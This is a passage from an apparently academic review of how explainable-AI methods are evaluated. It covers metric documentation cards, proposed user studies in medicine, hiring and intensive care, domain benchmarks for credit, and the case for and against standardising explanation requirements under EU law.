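The level of evaluation is included so that researchers don't draw conclusions about people from a purely technical score. The gaming field is for describing how a method could score high without improving the property the metric is supposed to measure. Researchers rarely discuss this when they propose a metric.

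The filled-in card for the deletion score usefully collects the score's known weaknesses in one place and includes a warning against using the score alone. But none of its twelve fields covers how to interpret the score, which is probably part of the reason the card's confusion over whether a high score is good or bad went uncorrected. A field for whether higher or lower is better, the score a random explanation gets, and any threshold would prevent such mistakes with little effort.

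Researchers can also complete the card's field for validation evidence without any evidence from outside the metric, because it covers sensitivity, stability and correlation with related metrics. The example reports how much computation the metric needs and how sensitive it is to the baseline, and neither shows that the score tracks faithfulness. A metric could have a complete card and still measure the wrong thing, though the card would make that easier for a reader to notice.

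Researchers must declare a target on the card, which partly addresses the problem of definitions, but they need not agree on one. Gipiškis and Kurasova don't claim that the card settles what explanations should be like, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper is the same as "fidelity" in another. It also does nothing directly about the shortage of documented deployments, because it records how a metric works and not what happened when somebody used an explanation.

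Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest adding the card to the checklists that conferences already require, starting with workshops, so that researchers use it. Language models could fill in factual fields such as the type of data, while researchers would write the fields that need judgement, including the gaming risk. That division seems sensible, but reviewers would have to check the fields that need judgement, because researchers have the most reason to be vague there. Few want to explain how their own metric can be gamed.

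### Reusable experiments and domain benchmarks

Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar wanted to standardise experiments. Stumpf and colleagues define each criterion in a common format that states what it means, whether the evidence comes from people or from the model, and whether it is objective or subjective. They then propose three experiments, none of which has been run as part of the seminar.

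The first plan uses medical images with five types of tumour, of which types 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart. Experts correct a model's labels, some with explanations and some without, and the researchers retrain the model on the corrections and test it on other images. Comparing the two groups is the right way to isolate the benefit of explanations, but the suggested set of 20 images is too small. It contains only three errors, so each expert's corrections will hardly change a network's accuracy. The seminar also left open whether to tell experts the model's real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%. The model would be right on 85% of these images, so a figure of 95% could make experts rely on the model too much.

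Another planned study would test whether people can judge the fairness of a system that screens job applicants. It would compare six interface designs and include applicants, hiring managers, job centre staff and watchdogs such as unions. Online participants could play applicants, though seminar attendees doubted that they could convincingly play hiring managers. Much of the evidence would come from questionnaires about perceived fairness, satisfaction and trust. Such ratings have poorly predicted how well people perform when given an explanation, so the study would need cases in which the researchers know the system is unfair.

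The plan for intensive care is the most complete. One bed is free, and a nurse chooses which patient gets it, first alone and then with the model's ranking. One group of nurses sees only the ranking, another also gets counterfactuals, and a third gets attributions that compare two patients. The model is right 80% of the time, and the researchers report results separately for its right and wrong rankings. They measure how often nurses follow a bad recommendation, how often they reject a good one, and how far down the true ranking the chosen patient is.

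The seminar left open how many decisions each nurse would make. If each made 20, she would see four wrong rankings. Estimating how often a group overrules the model to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 wrong rankings per group, even if every decision is independent. That requires 24 nurses per group, or 72 in all. The plan has no placebo group, and adding one would raise the total to 96 nurses.

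If several hospitals ran the same design, their results would be comparable, which would help with the shortage of usable cases. The common definitions help with the other cause, at least for those who adopt them. But the participants also saw that current types of explanation alone are not enough to judge whether the decision process, or what people are told about it, is fair. This limit matters for the law, and they concluded that audits need explanations "that XAI does not yet provide".

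Another proposal is to build a separate benchmark for each field. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested an early version when they called for a collection of loan discrimination cases. Nannini and colleagues give a good reason for separate benchmarks, which is that explanation methods are specific to the data, the task and the algorithm. A credit benchmark could begin with simple scorecards, for which Regulation B's methods give an exact list of reasons. Lenders could check whether SHAP or another method recovers that list before they use the method on a neural network. This would check the method independently without real deployments, but as with all planted answers, the results might not carry over to more complex models. Adding real loan refusals reviewed by lawyers would address the shortage of cases more directly.

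### Whether to standardise now

Those who want standards soon can point to the harm caused by waiting. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union said that delayed standards and slow preparation by national authorities had placed a heavier burden on companies than expected. Applicants are affected too, because the duties meant to protect them start later. Courts can't postpone their cases in the same way. CK's dispute was still open more than five years after the 2019 ruling, and each court had to work out for itself what an adequate explanation would contain. A common procedure would also let researchers combine results from different organisations, which they can rarely do when each organisation chooses its own settings.

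Nannini and colleagues argued in 2023 that standards bodies could not yet fully do the job, because researchers did not know what made an explanation good and had no settled benchmarks. They also feared that companies with little interest in explaining their systems would choose the easiest method that complied, or draw attention to the parts that looked acceptable. Later research made this fear more concrete by showing that blurring alone tends to improve a heatmap's ROAR score. If a standard had required a good ROAR score for market access, developers would have had a strong reason to blur their heatmaps, and regulators would have seen what looked like better explanations.

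The objection is much weaker against required records than against a required score. A standard could require providers to state the target property, the baseline, the exact settings and the result for a random explanation, without setting a pass mark. Deployers could record how often staff overruled the system, how often they were right to do so, and which complaints succeeded. Companies could still choose flattering settings, but others could see which ones they chose. However, such a standard gives providers less certainty than a pass mark would, and certainty is much of what they want from a harmonised standard.

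Confidentiality would remain an obstacle to sharing the records. The judgment in CK's case offers a partial solution, because a company that invokes trade secrets still has to show the protected information to a court or an authority. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarised the aim as letting people understand which of their data a company used "and how". An authority that has the formula and the data can check a company's explanation by running the model, and could publish how many explanations failed without revealing whose they were.
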